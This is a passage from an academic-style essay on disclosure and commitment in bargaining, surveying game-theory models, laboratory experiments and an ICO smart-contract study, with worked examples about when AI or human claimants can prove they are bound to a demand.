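### Proof of part of the truth

What an agent can prove may also depend on its type in more complicated ways. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) studied when the revelation principle still holds if the messages an agent can send depend on its true type. This principle says that a designer who can achieve a result with some scheme can also achieve it by asking agents for their types and giving them no reason to lie.

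Ball and Kattwinkel adapt an example of theirs with three types, each of which can pass as itself and one other: type 1 as type 2, type 2 as type 3, and type 3 as type 1. The principal wants to give a good to types 1 and 2 only. If she gives it to anyone who passes as either of them, type 3 also gets it by passing as type 1. If she instead gives it only to those who pass as type 2, types 1 and 2 can get it and type 3 can't, but type 1 has to misrepresent itself.

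Green and Laffont's condition for avoiding this problem is that if one type can pass as a second, and the second as a third, then the first can pass as the third directly. When it fails, a counterpart may do better by asking every claimant for the same document, even if some bound agents can produce it only by misdescribing how they are bound.

A second source of evidence can make up for weak proofs. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied several interested parties who speak in turn to a decision-maker and have a limited ability to prove what they say. They looked for ways she could reach full and correct conclusions while knowing very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If she knows that their preferences conflict, the speakers need surprisingly little ability to prove their claims. An earlier version, *Partial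 Provability in Communication Games*, includes political debates and trials among its examples.

A claimant can prove that a rule exists but can't prove that nothing overrides it. A rival could help here, because one who finds a spare key or a side contract can prove the claimant unbound by showing it. Suppose the rival wants to expose bluffers and finds any such override with probability r. At p = 0.3, if the rival has nothing to show, the counterpart's belief that the claimant is bound reaches 0.6 when r is at least 5/7 (about 71%). The claimant could defeat this check by paying the rival to keep quiet, since their interests would no longer conflict.

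Claimants may also offer a record of past behaviour, such as earlier negotiations in which they refused to back down. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies a hedge fund that shows investors its early trading record. The investors don't know when the record began, so the manager can cut off a bad beginning, and there might be a worse period before any record they see. Jiang finds that managers sometimes show early losses they could have hidden. Only a fund that has traded for long enough can show a long record, whereas almost any fund, including the worst, could show a very short one. By the same logic, a claimant that shows 50 negotiations, including a few early retreats, may be more credible than one that shows only its last five successes.

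A developer might not know whether its own agent would hold out, and might choose how carefully to find out. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who starts with no private information and can investigate secretly and for free. The paper shows that the receiver ends up knowing everything the sender learned, even if the sender can prove only part of it, as long as some message, interpreted as sceptically as possible, gets the sender a better response than the receiver would give with no new information. The ten-unit example meets this condition at p = 0.3, where proof turns resistance into a concession, but not at p = 0.7, where the counterpart concedes anyway.

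The sender, here the developer, can still benefit from not learning too much. Suppose that p = 0.3 and the developer cares only about winning concessions. If it can prove the result of any test, it does best with a lenient one that every bound agent and two in seven unbound agents pass. Half of all agents then pass, and 60% of those are bound. The counterpart concedes to the agents that pass but gains nothing from the test. If the counterpart could verify only conclusive proof, the developer would do best with an exact test, and the counterpart's payoff would rise from 3.5 to 4.1. Escudé finds more generally that receivers do best when the sender can prove only the best news.

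For programs that read each other's code, Duclaux and colleagues model partial evidence as a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be running. A cautious program can check each possible opponent for a proof that it would cooperate, then cooperate itself if the opponents with such proofs have a high enough total probability. Unlike DupocBot, which reads the opponent's exact code, this program can be exploited, because its actual opponent may not be one of those it found a proof for. In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. The researchers leave open whether the set of equilibrium outcomes always grows with transparency.

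### Proofs that arrive at random times

A bound agent may have no proof yet because it is waiting for an auditor or a court date. Suppose that p = 0.7, that bound claimants wait an average of 10 days for a certificate, and that the chance of it arriving at any moment doesn't depend on how long they have already waited. The share q of bound claimants with proof grows over time, so the counterpart's belief that a claimant without proof is bound falls from 0.7 at the start to 0.6 after 4.4 days, 0.46 after 10 days and 0.1 after 30.

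*Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) studies evidence that arrives this way and shows that dates matter too. Without a date, a sender can't prove that bad evidence is old, so the receiver has to average over the times at which it might have arrived. A dated certificate of commitment can also show that the claimant was bound before the talks began.

*Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2025) adds bluffing. Two parties divide a pie, and each privately knows whether its demand is justified. A justified party never accepts less than it demands, so it behaves like a bound agent. An unjustified party can make the same demand and give in at any time. One party, the challenger, can also issue an ultimatum, which forces its opponent either to yield or to let a court, an arbitrator or a war settle the dispute. A justified challenger gets opportunities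 to do this at random times and always takes them, while an unjustified one can bluff by issuing an ultimatum at any time. In the basic model, outside resolution always favours a justified party over an unjustified one.

A challenger's reputation is the probability that it is justified, given that the dispute is still going on. It grows at the rate

λ − γ + χ.

Here λ is the rate at which challengers give in, γ is the rate at which a justified challenger gets opportunities, and χ is the rate at which challengers of both kinds issue ultimatums. A challenger's reputation improves when it doesn't give in. When it doesn't issue an ultimatum, its reputation worsens if justified challengers issue ultimatums more often than unjustified ones, and improves if they issue them less often.

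Suppose that fighting an ultimatum costs the opponent 40% of the amount in dispute, and that unjustified challengers never win. The opponent then yields only if at least 60% of ultimatums come from justified challengers, and unjustified challengers bluff just often enough to keep the share at 60%. When the challenger's reputation is 0.3, an unjustified challenger bluffs at two-sevenths of the rate at which real opportunities arrive, so the lack of an ultimatum is evidence that the challenger is unjustified. When the reputation is 0.75, an unjustified challenger bluffs at twice the rate at which real opportunities arrive, so the lack of an ultimatum is evidence that the challenger is justified.

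The opponent's response follows the same logic as the k/3 rule for forged proofs. If the opponent is almost certainly unjustified, it yields with a probability equal to the cost of an ultimatum divided by the amount in dispute. Bluffing becomes riskier as the opponent's reputation for being justified grows, because a justified opponent always fights, and eventually unjustified challengers stop bluffing.

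Having these opportunities can help or hurt an unjustified challenger. It benefits only if its starting reputation is intermediate. Suppose that issuing an ultimatum costs 20% of the amount in dispute, that both sides give in at the same rate, and that opportunities are very frequent. Ekmekci and Zhang's formulas then imply that the challenger benefits if its reputation starts between 0.6 and 0.8 and its opponent's starts below 0.8. If an ultimatum costs 50%, the challenger never benefits. It also never benefits if it can't bluff more often than real opportunities arise.

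When justified parties are very rare, opportunities for outside resolution can only hurt the challenger. Suppose both sides discount the future at 10% a year and can choose from a wide range of demands. Without such opportunities, each side gets about half the pie. If a justified challenger would have one about once every three years, the challenger's share falls to about a quarter. Its opponent can make a very greedy demand and wait, because every month without an ultimatum is further evidence that the challenger has no case.

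The opponent can also promise in advance to fight every ultimatum, as members of a defence alliance do. Unjustified challengers then stop bluffing, but the opponent must bear the losses from fighting every justified challenger it meets. Ekmekci and Zhang find that this promise can help an opponent with a weak reputation, but hurts one with a strong reputation when the challenger is weak. The promise can make conflict more or less likely overall.

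## Why a bound agent may withhold its proof

A claimant that can prove its commitment may still choose not to. The proof may cost too much, it may reveal other information to the counterpart, or the claimant may do worse if the counterpart knows the claimant is bound. A missing proof reveals something different in each case. Unless the text credits a source, the calculations that use the ten-unit example and the numbers put into other people's models are original.

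### When proof costs something

Suppose product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a seller must pay c to prove its quality. If every seller below some cutoff t stays silent, the average quality among them is t/2, so that is what buyers pay for silence. A seller exactly at the cutoff gets t − c with proof and t/2 without, and the two are equal when

t = 2c.

If proof costs 0.1, the lowest fifth of sellers stay silent and get a price of 0.1. Buyers still think less of a silent seller, but they can no longer conclude that the seller is the worst one. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody proves anything.

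Two papers from the early 1980s, by Boyan Jovanovic and by Robert Verrecchia, introduced this kind of cost. According to Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia found in 1983 that the cutoff rises with the cost, and later that it is lower when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. Zhu notes in lecture slides that the cost may also fall over time, which lowers the cutoff. In the example, a drop in cost from 0.25 to 0.1 would lead sellers between 0.2 and 0.5 to disclose, and silence would become worse news.

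Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that sellers disclose more than is good for society, and that the government should subsidise sales without disclosure. In the example, disclosure is excessive because four sellers in five each spend 0.1 on proofs that only change how money is divided among sellers. Jovanovic advised caution because the result seems to depend on features of the model, such as the impossibility of lying.

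Whether proof is wasteful in the ten-unit example depends on p, the share of bound claimants. At p = 0.3, a bound claimant gets nothing without proof and 8 − c with it, where c is the cost of proof, so it gives proof whenever c is below 8. This proof isn't wasteful, because it avoids a conflict that would destroy 10 units. If anything, bound claimants give too little proof, since a claimant won't spend 9 units to save 10 when 2 of the 10 go to the counterpart.

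At p = 0.7, the pooling equilibrium, in which nobody gives proof, was fragile when proof was free. Any positive cost gives bound claimants a reason to withhold proof as long as they are sure of a concession without it. The equilibrium in which every bound claimant gives proof also survives at any cost below 8, but Jovanovic's complaint applies to it. With a cost of 1, proof lowers the two sides' average combined payoff from 10 units to 9.3 without preventing any conflict.

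These results again depend on counterparts being alike. In the variant where counterparts differ in how much they value conceding, a bound claimant at p = 0.7 gets 5.6 on average without proof. It will then give up as much as 2.4 units to be recognised as bound, even if no other bound claimant does. So when counterparts vary, a small loss from proving commitment isn't enough to keep bound claimants silent.

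### When the cost is private

The counterpart may not know what a proof would cost the claimant. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, model managers who each know their firm's value x and their own cost c of disclosing it. If investors pay P for a silent firm, managers stay silent when x − c is below P, so P has to satisfy

P = the average of x among firms with x < P + c.

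If c is the same for every agent, the equation gives the models of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If c is zero for some agents and infinite for the rest, it gives Dye's model, because having no evidence is like facing an infinite cost. The earlier question of what silence means when some agents lack proof is therefore a special case of what it means when the cost of proof varies between agents.

Uncertainty about the cost of proof can itself produce silence. Suppose half of the sellers in the example pay nothing for proof and half pay 0.2, so the average cost is still 0.1. The price a silent seller receives then rises from 0.10 to 0.14, and the share of silent sellers rises from 20% to 24%, including some with quality as high as 0.34. Bertomeu and colleagues find more generally that when costs are low, greater uncertainty about them makes disclosure less likely. They also fitted their model to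 managers' earnings forecasts and found strong support for costs that vary. Many of the forecasts were bad news that a fixed cost would have kept hidden.

A positive cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure. In their model, a full-disclosure equilibrium exists exactly when no firm's cost exceeds its value, but there may be other equilibria too. In one of their examples, with a fixed cost of 3, investors might pay about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8 for a silent firm, depending on the equilibrium. In the middle equilibrium, a higher cost leads to more disclosure.

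To choose between equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues ask whether managers could credibly propose a more favorable interpretation of silence. The proposal is credible if investors would be right to accept it, given which managers gain from making it. This test always selects the equilibrium with the least disclosure. At p = 0.7 in the ten-unit example, a claimant could say, "Treat me as you would if nobody sent proofs." Bound claimants would save the cost of proof and unbound ones would gain 3 units, so all of them would say it and the counterpart would be right to keep its belief at 0.7. At p = 0.3 the same proposal wouldn't help claimants, because a counterpart with a belief of 0.3 resists.

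Bertomeu and colleagues also consider managers who can publicly waste money. A firm that can't afford verification could waste an amount equal to its value, and investors could infer the value from the amount. This equilibrium is rather unattractive because the manager ends up with nothing. Waste works better for a bound claimant at p = 0.3. An unbound claimant gains only 3 units from a successful bluff, so it won't burn 3.1 units to get a concession, but a bound claimant will, since that leaves it with 4.9 units instead of 0. The counterpart has to see the money being burned and be sure that the claimant gets none of it back. If so, a bound claimant has no reason to pay more than about 3 units for a proof, and one whose proof would cost 20 can still distinguish itself by burning money.

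### What proof costs an AI agent

The computation needed to prove a commitment may be trivial for a program that refuses everything below 8, and formal proofs about software are getting easier to produce. A commitment is harder to prove if it is part of a complicated agent's character. Clifton suggests that the only way to learn how willing some very complex agents are to fight may be to run computationally intensive simulations of what they would do in hypothetical situations. The counterpart then has to run the simulations or trust somebody who did.

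Proof can also take time. If the ten units lose 10% of their value during an audit, the claimant's 8 units shrink to 7.2 and the counterpart's 2 to 1.8, and the auditor's fee adds to the loss. Clifton raises a more serious case, in which agents that are opaque to one another might have to design more transparent successors before they could prove anything. An agent that spent time on this could fall behind its rivals.

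A bound agent may also withhold its proof to preserve flexibility. An agent already bound to refuse less than 8 loses no flexibility by proving exactly that, but the available proofs often bind it more tightly. For example, a small program that controls an agent's acceptances can't make an exception if the owner's circumstances change. Escrow requires a claimant to lock up its stake, and locking up eight units for a year at 5% interest costs 0.4 units.

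A claimant weighs all of these costs against what it could win. At p = 0.3, a claimant demanding 80% of a disputed $100,000 would pay $1,000 for an audit, while one demanding 80% of $100 would not. A missing proof is therefore strong evidence against the claim in a large dispute but weak evidence in a small one, unless the claimant could reuse a proof it already has.

### When proof reveals too much

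An inspection may show more than the claimant wants to prove. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the formulas for the earlier example of a country with a strong army that refuses to let inspectors in.

Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1. If country 2 refuses, they fight, and the winner takes everything. Suppose that country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 to country 2 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so these are the smallest shares it will accept in each case.

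An offer of 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves country 1 with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 leaves it with 0.8 if country 2 is weak, and leads to a war worth 0.2 to country 1 if country 2 is strong. If q is the probability that country 2 is strong, the low offer is worth

0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q,

which is more than 0.4 when q is below 2/3. Country 1 then makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

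Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also discover country 2's weak point, which is in one of two places. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Once it knows the place, it will attack. If country 2 loses 0.05 from the attack, a strong country 2 ends up with 0.55 after an inspection and 0.6 after a war, so it chooses war.

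In this model, even a tiny loss from exposure is enough to keep a strong country 2 from proving its strength. Country 1 makes the offer, so it would keep everything saved by avoiding war, and country 2 would gain nothing from the proof. If country 2 instead received half of the 0.2 saved, it would get 0.7 and would accept an inspection that reduced its payoff by less than 0.1.

A weak country 2 also refuses inspection, since it has the same secret to protect and nothing to gain. A refusal therefore leaves country 1's belief at q. If there were no weak point, a refusal would suggest a weak army. A counterpart should consider what else a claimant's code would reveal before applying the sceptical belief to a claimant that won't open it. DiGiovanni and Clifton make the same point about AI agents, which could expose something exploitable by showing their source code, or all the parameters of a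 neural network whose parts aren't cleanly separated.

### Disclosure on conditions

The remedy is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals information only if the other side has first committed to using it in a stated way. In the example, country 2 admits inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and not to attack the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3, so each gets 0.1 more than it would from a war.

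Country 1 might still object to these terms, because they give a weak country 2 a share of 0.3 instead of 0.2. With q = 0.3, country 1 would average 0.58 under them and 0.62 from making the low offer. Terms that gave a strong country 0.65 and a weak one 0.2 would raise country 1's average to about 0.67 and still be better than war for a strong country 2.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agreements of this kind are possible in general. Each player submits a device that reads the others' devices and determines what the player reveals, to whom, and how it acts. If all the devices match, they reveal everything to one another and carry out an agreed plan. A player that submits anything else learns nothing from the others, and their devices punish it. The equilibrium outcomes are exactly those that are feasible and give every type of every player at least as much as it could get while the others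 punish it.

Earlier theorems of this kind also required that no type could gain by posing as another. That would rule out the terms above, since a weak country would pose as a strong one to get 0.7. Verification removes this requirement. The theorem needs a good deal in return:

- Players can prove their exact type, and nobody can forge such a proof.
- Each device can read the others and respond to them, and it really does control what its owner reveals and does.
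- The devices carry out punishments even when punishing is costly.
- Players agree on the probabilities of the types, share a source of randomness, and aim at the same plan.

Requiring devices to match exactly is fragile, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a program that judges other programs by what they do. It reveals its information if the others reveal theirs and act as planned. Two such programs could wait for each other forever, so each goes first with a small probability ε. This lets a player gain by cheating. By the paper's formula, the gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game if ε is 1%, and about 23% if ε is 10%.

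Reading a program to check its conditions may give away the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping an agent's strategy in a separate module from its private information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything another agent's device has refused to disclose. The enclave in an NDAI agreement works in much the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had the required transparency and ability to commit, and that independently trained networks might not understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that having to reveal strategies or source code may be impractical.

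When an agent can separate the parts of its information, revealing only some of them is simpler than setting conditions on disclosure. If country 2 could prove its strength without showing its weak point, the unraveling argument would apply again and nobody would need conditions. But partial disclosure can't do everything conditional disclosure can. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two firms that bid for a good and pay their bids whether or not they win. In one equilibrium, neither reveals how much it values the good, and a firm that values it at 0.8 gains 0.32 on average. If the firms could make disclosure and bids conditional, the firm with the lower value could bid nothing and the other almost nothing, which would raise that average gain to nearly 0.64. Without such conditions, the firm with the lower value would do better by pretending to be the one with the higher value.

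Clifton sorts the reasons for non-disclosure by whether an agent is unable or unwilling to disclose.

| Kind of disclosure | Is the agent able to? | Is it willing to? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, without conditions | Perhaps not, for instance because the facts are too hard to compute | Only sometimes, because unraveling has its own conditions |
| Part, without conditions | Perhaps not, because the rest may be hard to hold back | Often, even when it would not disclose everything |
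| On condition that the other side commits first | Perhaps not | Yes, in at least one equilibrium |

Clifton concludes from the last row that an agent that doesn't disclose even conditionally must be unable to disclose. This is a little too strong, since agents may end up in a worse equilibrium even when a better one exists. Clifton lists that possibility separately and considers it unlikely.

The last row suggests how a counterpart could make silence more informative. In the ten-unit example at p = 0.3, it could offer to bind itself to concede if an inspection finds the claimant is bound, and to use nothing else the inspection shows. This would raise the counterpart's average payoff from 3.5 to 4.1. A bound claimant would get 8 without exposing anything, so a claimant that declined would have to be unbound or have no usable proof. The counterpart should make this offer only when claimants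 can no longer bind themselves, because an earlier offer would encourage them to do so.

### When a bound agent would rather not be known

So far, bound claimants have wanted the counterpart to know that they are bound. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, provide a way to check this. They draw an arrow from one type to another if the first would do better by passing for the second than by being known for what it is. The ten-unit example has no arrow from bound to unbound, but it has one from unbound to bound, because an unbound claimant gets 8 if the counterpart thinks it is bound and 5 otherwise.

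A worst-case type for a message is one that no other type able to send the message wants to be mistaken for. If the counterpart attributes the message to that type, nobody gains by sending it to hide something. In the ten-unit example, the worst-case type for silence is the unbound claimant, which is why the sceptical belief works.

The arrows change if appearing bound carries a penalty. Suppose a regulator fines any claimant it believes is bound to a threat, or the counterpart strikes first against such claimants, and either response lowers the claimant's payoff by s units.

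| Loss from being taken for bound (s) | Does an unbound claimant want to pass for bound? | Does a bound claimant want to pass for unbound? | What the counterpart can infer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 3 | yes | no | a claimant without proof is unbound |
| Between 3 and 8 | no | no | a bare claim to be bound is true |
| More than 8 | no | yes | a claimant that could prove it is free, and doesn't, is bound |

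With a moderate penalty, cheap talk works. An unbound claimant prefers 5 to 8 − s, and a bound one prefers the penalty to a fight, so both tell the truth and neither needs a proof. Such a penalty also makes binding pointless for anyone who could otherwise get 5. With a severe penalty, bound claimants hide their commitment and the sceptical belief is reversed. At p = 0.3, if no agent can prove that it is free, the counterpart resists everyone and 30% of encounters end in conflict.

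Revealing a commitment before it takes effect can also be dangerous. Clifton notes that a country may attack a rival it expects to become much stronger. Similarly, a claimant that proves it will be bound from next month gives the counterpart until then to act against it.

A claimant bound to give in also has something to hide. Its owner may, for example, have told it to accept any offer of at least 1 unit. If the counterpart knew this, it would offer 1 and keep 9. This claimant would like to pass for either of the others, and neither of them wants to pass for it, so it is now the worst-case type. A silent claimant may therefore be unbound or bound in a way that works against it. If offering 1 to an unbound claimant leads to no deal, the counterpart should risk offering 1 to a silent claimant only when more than five in nine silent claimants are bound to give in, since it can get 5 from either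 kind by resisting. Above that share, unbound claimants would want to prove that they are free to refuse, and Kelkar and colleagues' proof that an owner can use a key without restriction would then be of some use to them.

### When types want to pass for one another

In all these cases the arrows point in a consistent direction, but in other cases they form a loop. In an example by Hagenbach and colleagues, an adviser has evidence about whether policy A or policy B would suit a decision-maker, and also has a private favourite. An adviser who favours A but has evidence for B would like to pass for one who favours B but has evidence for A, because the decision-maker would then choose A. The second adviser would like to pass for the first so that the decision-maker chooses B.

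If the adviser shows no evidence, the decision-maker can't deter concealment by assuming the adviser is one particular type, because some other type would gain from that assumption. Full disclosure is then possible only if the decision-maker can respond to silence with a third option, keeping the status quo. The decision-maker must be willing to do this when unsure, and the adviser must dislike the status quo even more than the wrong policy.

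Hagenbach and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if there are no such loops and every type can prove exactly what it is. They also prove that there are no loops if every type prefers to look stronger, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, or under some weaker conditions. When there are loops, letting players make more kinds of partial statements can eliminate full disclosure, because a new vague message may have no worst-case type.

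The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria, such as the pooling equilibrium at p = 0.7. The loops seem to affect how people behave. In *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found that receivers did better in games without loops and senders did better in games with them. Senders disclosed everything when their interests matched the receiver's and sent vague messages otherwise.

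### When the counterpart sets the terms

A strong country 2 gained nothing from proving its strength because country 1 made the offer. Ali and colleagues study this situation in general and find that almost any pattern of disclosure can then be an equilibrium. They assume that an agent never strictly gains by revealing its exact type, that every message has a worst-case type, and that small changes in the counterpart's belief don't have to cause large changes in its response. Under these assumptions, some equilibrium of voluntary disclosure gives both sides nearly the same average payoffs as any given scheme by which an outsider who knew the agent's type could inform the counterpart.

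Ali and colleagues' main application is the earlier example of a buyer who discloses information to a monopolist before it sets a price. Suppose the buyer's value for the product is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The last row of the table comes from limits that Ali and colleagues cite, and the other rows come from direct calculation.

| What the buyer discloses | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average profit |
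| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Her exact value | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only whether it is above 1/2, between 1/4 and 1/2, between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| The best pattern for her | almost 0.25 | just over 0.25 |

In the third row, the seller charges the lowest value in the band, so every buyer gets the product. If a buyer says something unexpected, the seller assumes the highest value consistent with her statement and charges that, so no buyer gains by departing from the pattern. The seller is as sceptical as Grossman's buyers were, but here scepticism can support full, partial or no disclosure. When no buyer discloses anything, the seller learns nothing about a buyer's value from her silence.

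The result also covers a legislator who can veto proposals. If she reveals which policies she would accept, she gets one she barely prefers to the status quo. The result still holds if the buyer sometimes names the price, because her disclosure then matters only when the seller names it. It can fail when there are only a few types, each common.

A claimant bound to a minimum is in a similar position if the counterpart makes a final offer. Suppose each claimant refuses any offer below its floor, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 units, and neither side gets anything without a deal. If no claimant gives proof, the counterpart does best by offering 5. A claimant with a floor of 3 would then get 5 by staying silent but only 3 by proving its floor. A claimant with a floor of 7 would get nothing unless it proved its floor, in which case it would get 7.

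(If the floor of 7 were instead the value of a deal available elsewhere, proof would gain that claimant nothing, because it could get 7 anyway. The first assumption of Ali and colleagues would then hold.)

Claimants with floors above 5 therefore give proof, and those with floors below 5 don't. The counterpart can conclude that a silent claimant has a floor of 5 or less, but its best offer is still 5, because a lower offer would lose too many deals. An offer of 4, for example, would be accepted four times in five and leave the counterpart with 6 units each time, an average of 4.8, while an offer of 5 is always accepted and leaves it with 5. The unraveling stops halfway because every silent claimant with a floor above zero is bound to some extent but gets 5 by not showing how weak its commitment is.

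## Whether people and AI agents treat a missing proof as bad news

The calculations so far assume that the counterpart draws the right conclusion from a missing proof. Real people often don't. In laboratory games they tend to think too well of those who stay silent, and buyers of crypto tokens in 2017 seem to have ignored whether sellers had put their promises into code. Language models put some trust in unproven claims and react strongly to a proof that fails, but the experiments below provide less evidence about how they react when a claimant could have sent a proof and didn't. (The calculations that use the ten-unit and five-quality examples are original, as before.)

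### Silence in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unraveling argument with a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, a pattern that in theory shouldn't last.

Senders kept withholding information because many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what had been withheld. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. Jin and colleagues found that these expectations were accurate on average, so the senders who kept quiet were responding sensibly.

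The earlier example with five product qualities shows how this stops the unraveling. Suppose six buyers in ten treat silence as no news and pay 3, the average quality, while the other four correctly work out who stays silent. Sellers of quality 1 and 2 then stay silent and get

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4

on average, which is more than either could get with proof. A seller of quality 3 still does better by giving proof. The process ends one step early, even though every seller is acting rationally.

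Without repeated feedback, receivers in the experiment did not become skeptical enough of silent senders. Somebody who keeps finding out what silent senders were hiding can learn to expect the worst. But a counterpart in the ten-unit example finds out whether a claimant was bluffing only if it resists. If it concedes to a claimant that offers only its word, it gets 2 units either way. The most credulous counterparts therefore learn the least from experience, unless somebody audits claimants afterwards.

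### How much scepticism is enough

A counterpart that can only concede or resist can choose correctly without being perfectly sceptical. At p = 0.7, if every bound claimant gives proof, its belief that a claimant without proof is bound should fall to zero. But it will resist as long as that belief falls below 0.6, so halving it to 0.35 still leads to the right choice. At p = 0.3, it resists even if it ignores the missing proof. Buyers who pay in proportion to expected quality have no such margin for error, so every mistake about what silence means costs them something.

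Credulity does more harm when claimants can choose whether to bind. Suppose a share n of counterparts concede to anyone who claims to be bound, the rest resist anyone without proof, and claimants can't tell which kind they will meet. A bluffer gets 8 from the credulous and 5 from the others, or 5 + 3n on average. A claimant that binds and proves it gets 8 − k, where k is again what binding and proof cost it. So it binds only if

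k < 3(1 − n).

If two-thirds of counterparts are credulous, only claimants whose cost of binding, k, is below 1 unit bind themselves. If k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3, a third of claimants bind themselves and the other two-thirds bluff. Credulous counterparts may once have been right to believe that most claimants are bound, but their own behaviour makes the belief false.

Sceptical counterparts do better when most others are credulous. If nobody were credulous, every claimant in this example would bind itself and prove it, and each counterpart would get 2. When two-thirds are credulous, a sceptical counterpart gets 5 from each bluffer and 2 from each bound claimant, an average of 4, while a credulous one still gets 2.

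### Messages that can and can't lie

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) compared verifiable messages with cheap talk in a single experiment. A sender wants the receiver to choose a high action, and the receiver wants to do so only if the state of the world is high. The sender can say anything under cheap talk, but with verifiable messages must either report the state truthfully or stay silent.

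The experiment also varied how strongly the sender was committed to a plan for what to report. The sender announced a plan, learned the state, and could then secretly revise the plan. The message came from the announced plan with a known probability, and otherwise from the revised one. A higher probability meant stronger commitment.

The ten-unit example illustrates what the theory predicts. Suppose the state is high 30% of the time and the receiver chooses the high action only if it believes the probability of a high state is at least 0.6.

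| | Sender isn't bound to a plan | Sender is fully bound to a plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender can lie | The receiver learns nothing and never chooses the high action | The sender reports "high" in every high state and in two of every seven low states |
| Sender can only stay silent | The sender proves every high state, so silence means the state is low | The sender stays silent in every high state and in two of every seven low states, and proves the rest are low |

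In both cells on the right, the receiver's belief after the favourable message is 0.6, and the receiver chooses the high action half the time. So commitment should make messages more informative when the sender can lie and less informative when the sender can't, until the rule on lying no longer matters.

On average, senders conveyed more information when their messages were verifiable, as the theory predicts, and receivers responded more to an announced plan when it was more likely to bind the sender. The second result suggests that people distinguish between strong and weak commitments, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a credible one. But Fréchette and colleagues told receivers how likely the plan was to bind, whereas a counterpart in a negotiation has to guess.

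When senders were barely bound to a plan, they conveyed less information than predicted with verifiable messages and more than predicted with cheap talk. Fréchette and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier experiments. In the cheap-talk experiments they review, receivers were also often too trusting. In one, by Forsythe and others, theory predicted no trade even when people could talk, but people traded more when they could talk, partly because the receivers were gullible.

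When senders were fully bound, the errors went the other way: verifiable messages conveyed more than cheap talk, although the two should have been equally informative. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some senders have "commitment blindness", meaning they act as if they weren't bound at all. Such a sender proves every high state, even though committing to stay silent would lead receivers to choose the high action more often.

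The pooling equilibrium at p = 0.7 survives only if at most 5 in 14 bound claimants give proof out of habit. If people with good evidence tend to show it even when they would do better to keep quiet, the share may easily exceed that limit. A missing proof would then be informative even if nobody gave proof for strategic reasons.

People can also obscure the evidence they show. Fréchette and colleagues cite two experiments, one by de Clippel and Rozen, in which senders did this strategically with verifiable information. A claimant could do the same by hiding a simple commitment in a very long program.

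### Promises that code could have proven

Outside the laboratory, full disclosure often doesn't happen. Fréchette and colleagues cite work by Mathios on nutrition labels and by Jin and Leslie on restaurant hygiene grades, both of which found that unraveling was incomplete. In those markets, the hidden fact was product quality. A study of crypto tokens comes much closer to commitment, because the sellers made promises about their own future conduct.

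In an initial coin offering, a company raises money by selling tokens, which are digital assets on a blockchain. Buyers typically get the right to use or help govern a network that the company has yet to build. In 2017, 453 offerings raised an estimated $6.58 billion. In *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) compared the sellers' marketing documents with their smart contracts for the 50 offerings that raised the most, about $2.6 billion in total.

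Buyers had good reason to want the founders bound, since founders could dilute everyone else's holdings by creating tokens at will, or sell their own tokens immediately and leave with the money. A smart contract can prevent both by capping the number of tokens and locking up the founders' share until a set date. Some sellers also promised to destroy, or "burn", tokens to make the rest scarcer.

Cohney and colleagues could read the code of 45 tokens.

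| Promise | Sellers that made it | Sellers that also put it in code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the supply of tokens | 40 | 29 |
| Destroy some tokens | 19 | 12 |
| Delay sales by insiders | 36 | 11 |

For 12 of the 50 tokens, the code also let somebody change the rules later, and only four of those sellers had disclosed this. Across the four measures, 14 tokens had no mismatch between documents and code, 19 had one, 12 had two, three had three, and one had all four.

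The messaging company Kik, which sold a token called Kin, wrote only some of its promises into code. It promised to release its own 30% of the tokens in ten quarterly instalments, and the smart contract did so. It also set out a detailed schedule for another 60%, which belonged to a foundation, but Cohney and colleagues found no code that implemented this schedule. Whoever held the keys to a second smart contract controlled that share. Polybius, a planned digital bank, told buyers that it would amend its smart contract to let them vote. But the code also let Polybius replace the token's rules altogether, and the change took effect after three days for every holder who didn't opt out.

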